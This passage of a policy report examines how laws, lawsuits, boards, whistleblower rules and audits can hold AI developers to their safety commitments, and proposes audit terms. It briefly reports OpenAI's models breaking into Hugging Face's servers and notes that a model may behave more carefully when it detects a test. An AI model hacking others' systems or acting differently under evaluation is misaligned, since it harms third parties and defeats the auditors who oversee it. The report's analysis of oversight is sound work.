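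New York's law is stronger in other respects. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation. But the rules on frameworks use California's language, so companies will probably be just as free to rewrite their frameworks.

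Both laws also define incidents narrowly. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's servers may therefore fall outside the act, unless it did enormous damage or deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the act did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face.

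State laws could also stop applying. Federal law can pre-empt SB 53, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal any state law, but an auditor should treat a successful challenge as a change in the company's incentives and ask which safeguards it would keep afterwards.

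EU obligations are harder for a company to escape by editing a document. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must send the Commission their safety frameworks and any updates. A company that leaves the code still has to meet the act's obligations another way. The act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but the threat is a weaker deterrent than that figure suggests because the Commission has never imposed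 such a fine.

### Lawsuits over broken promises and injuries

Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary commitment some legal force. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard it has removed can face a lawsuit even if no law required the safeguard. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of breaking an earlier order about its privacy promises. However, a company can usually avoid a deception charge by openly withdrawing the promise. An auditor should therefore keep dated copies of the safety claims on product pages and in sales material, because companies change these with less notice than they change their frameworks.

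California is now testing how far such law reaches. Its attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and issued a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the deception claims. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, developers could be liable for a harm that SB 53's incident rules missed.

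In a product-liability suit, injured people can argue that a product's design was defective whether or not the company promised safety, so the company can't escape by rewriting a policy. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the death of a 14-year-old user. OpenAI also faces suits over deaths, which could give it a financial reason to maintain its crisis safeguards for years. Liability is weaker protection against harms that are hard to trace to one product, such as a slightly worse decision after a flattering answer.

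### Boards, trusts and employees who speak up

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, so the law allows them to accept lower profits for the sake of safety but does not require it. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so people harmed by the product cannot. Shareholders who sue generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

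A company can also give up this status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Musk's xAI had dropped it by May 2024, so the public did not know for more than a year.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power, because it can choose a majority of the company's directors. However, Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. An auditor should ask what majority that takes and how many shareholders would have to agree, because the trust protects a safeguard much less if four investors are enough to change its rules than if it takes forty.

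OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors, and one of the foundation's committees can stop a release on safety grounds. In 2025, OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company's directors would set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. This commitment is harder to drop than an internal policy because the attorneys general are outsiders with legal powers. But the foundation started with only about a quarter of the company's shares, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Minutes of a meeting at which the safety committee delayed a profitable product would be better evidence that the safeguard would hold than the committee's formal powers are.

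Formal powers are little use if nobody reports that a safeguard is gone. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

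This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. An engineer who sees a sales team weaken a safeguard against flattery would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but a profitable company that removes an unprofitable safeguard may not be breaking any law. Frances Haugen, whose documents made it possible to study Facebook's trade-offs, was a product manager and would probably also fall outside the new protection.

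### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires social networks and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any for the next 12, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

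In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, auditors judged that platforms met most of the obligations assessed but failed some. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been most useful. The audits also focused on whether a platform had a process, but a platform can complete a risk assessment on time and still leave out its most dangerous product, as X did with Grok.

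The same law gives researchers a right to some of the platforms' data, so an auditor does not have to rely entirely on a firm that the platform pays. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. Getting access has been slow. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after opening its investigation. An auditor who needs a baseline should therefore apply long before an election or a change of owner.

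### The White House Accord

The newest US scheme for outside checks on AI developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on each model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

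The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on, with SpaceX now in xAI's place.

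| Deadline | Commitment | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Its size, and whether it can stop a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical controls | How demanding the controls will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Whether all six will use the same ones |
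| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether outsiders will see what it finds |

The last commitment is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date.

A company could keep the promise on auditors by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then gives them a favourable report. Desai runs an audit company that would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can check her point against the accord's text. The clause quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants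 Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to judge whether the controls are operating as intended, so a control could pass even if it is too weak.

The accord does poorly on the five questions at the start of this section. A company can leave at any time without anyone's consent or any legal penalty. The accord's main strength is publicity, because journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have named an auditor. The answers will be weak evidence of a company's values, since naming an auditor takes little effort.

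### Proposals for binding rules

Some of the signatories have also asked for laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking in August for a tougher version. In the autumn, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

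David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The objection has some merit because compliance has fixed costs. Outside testing at $20 million a year would cost a company with sales of $50 billion 0.04% of its revenue, but a company with sales of $500 million 4%. Large developers might therefore gain from a rule even if it did little for safety.

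A rule can benefit its supporters and still protect the public. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that rivals might carry on, and a law that binds everyone would remove that problem. An auditor can look at a rule's details to judge whether a company supports it to protect the public or only to hold back competitors. A leader that only wanted to hold back smaller competitors would be unlikely to choose a waiting period, because it applies most heavily to whoever is ahead. A licence with an expensive application would suit that purpose better.

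A company's support for a law reveals little about w, because the law would cost its rivals money too. Following the proposed rule before it becomes law would reveal more. For example, Anthropic could admit permanent outside evaluators now.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested how that arrangement affects audit results. Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

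Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians did back-checks, returning to some plants soon after the audit to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants under it reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

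These numbers show that a favourable audit can be weak evidence of compliance. Of 100 plants, 41 complied and 7 failed their audits. If all 7 were violators, the 93 that passed included 41 compliant plants and 52 violators, so passing raised the probability that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%. If the new system cut the 52 false passes by 80%, to about 10, a pass would raise the probability to 41 ÷ 51, or 80%.

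Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central payment. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them based on the audits, and the accord provides no regulator with that power.

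### Conduct that held only during tests

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during an audit. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signals such as steering position, speed and engine running time to detect an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, and the US Environmental Protection Agency found that on the road the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

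The official laboratory never caught this because its test was predictable. In work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The road test had revealed a discrepancy, but the company admitted the truth only in September 2015, after regulators used their power to block sales and refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

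An AI developer could copy Volkswagen by giving known auditors a more careful version of its model. A model could also behave more carefully during tests without any plan to deceive, if it detects that it is being tested. An auditor who finds a difference in behaviour between tests and normal use should therefore report it before deciding who, if anyone, intended it.

### Terms an AI auditor should insist on

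The Gujarat results suggest that a company should not choose its auditor or control the fee. The six signatories of the accord could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors at random from a qualified list. The list might be short because few firms can test frontier models. The body would also have to exclude firms that had recently sold services to the company being audited. If a company insists on choosing its auditor, a fixed fee paid in advance and a single term of several years would at least remove the threat of losing next year's contract.

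A second team should repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. If the auditor softens 10% of 200 findings and the team repeats the work behind 20 of them, the chance that it checks at least one softened finding is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The auditor must not know in advance which findings the team will check.

The Volkswagen case is a reason to test the product that customers use. Besides any special access, the auditor needs ordinary paid and free accounts that the company can't identify, and written permission to use them so that the company can't ban those accounts for breaking its terms. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 500 questions asked through the official audit account and 6% of 500 asked through ordinary accounts. The gap of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 6.4, so the auditor should ask for an explanation. The company should also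 keep a dated record of every model version, system prompt and filter setting, with proof of which ones each account received.

An auditor can test what the safeguard does now, but to learn what the company plans to do with it, the auditor needs launch memos, rejected proposals, forecasts of lost revenue, and the right to interview staff without their managers present. The contract should name these records, because a company that agrees only to "reasonable access" can decide later what is reasonable.

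The auditor should also be free to publish its scope, methods and conclusions without the company's approval. The company may need time to fix a security flaw, or have good reason to keep details about weapons out of the public version. A fixed limit on delays, such as 90 days, and a confidential copy for a regulator would prevent the company from using these reasons to suppress a result. The auditor should be able to disclose publicly if the company refuses access to a record or ends the contract early.
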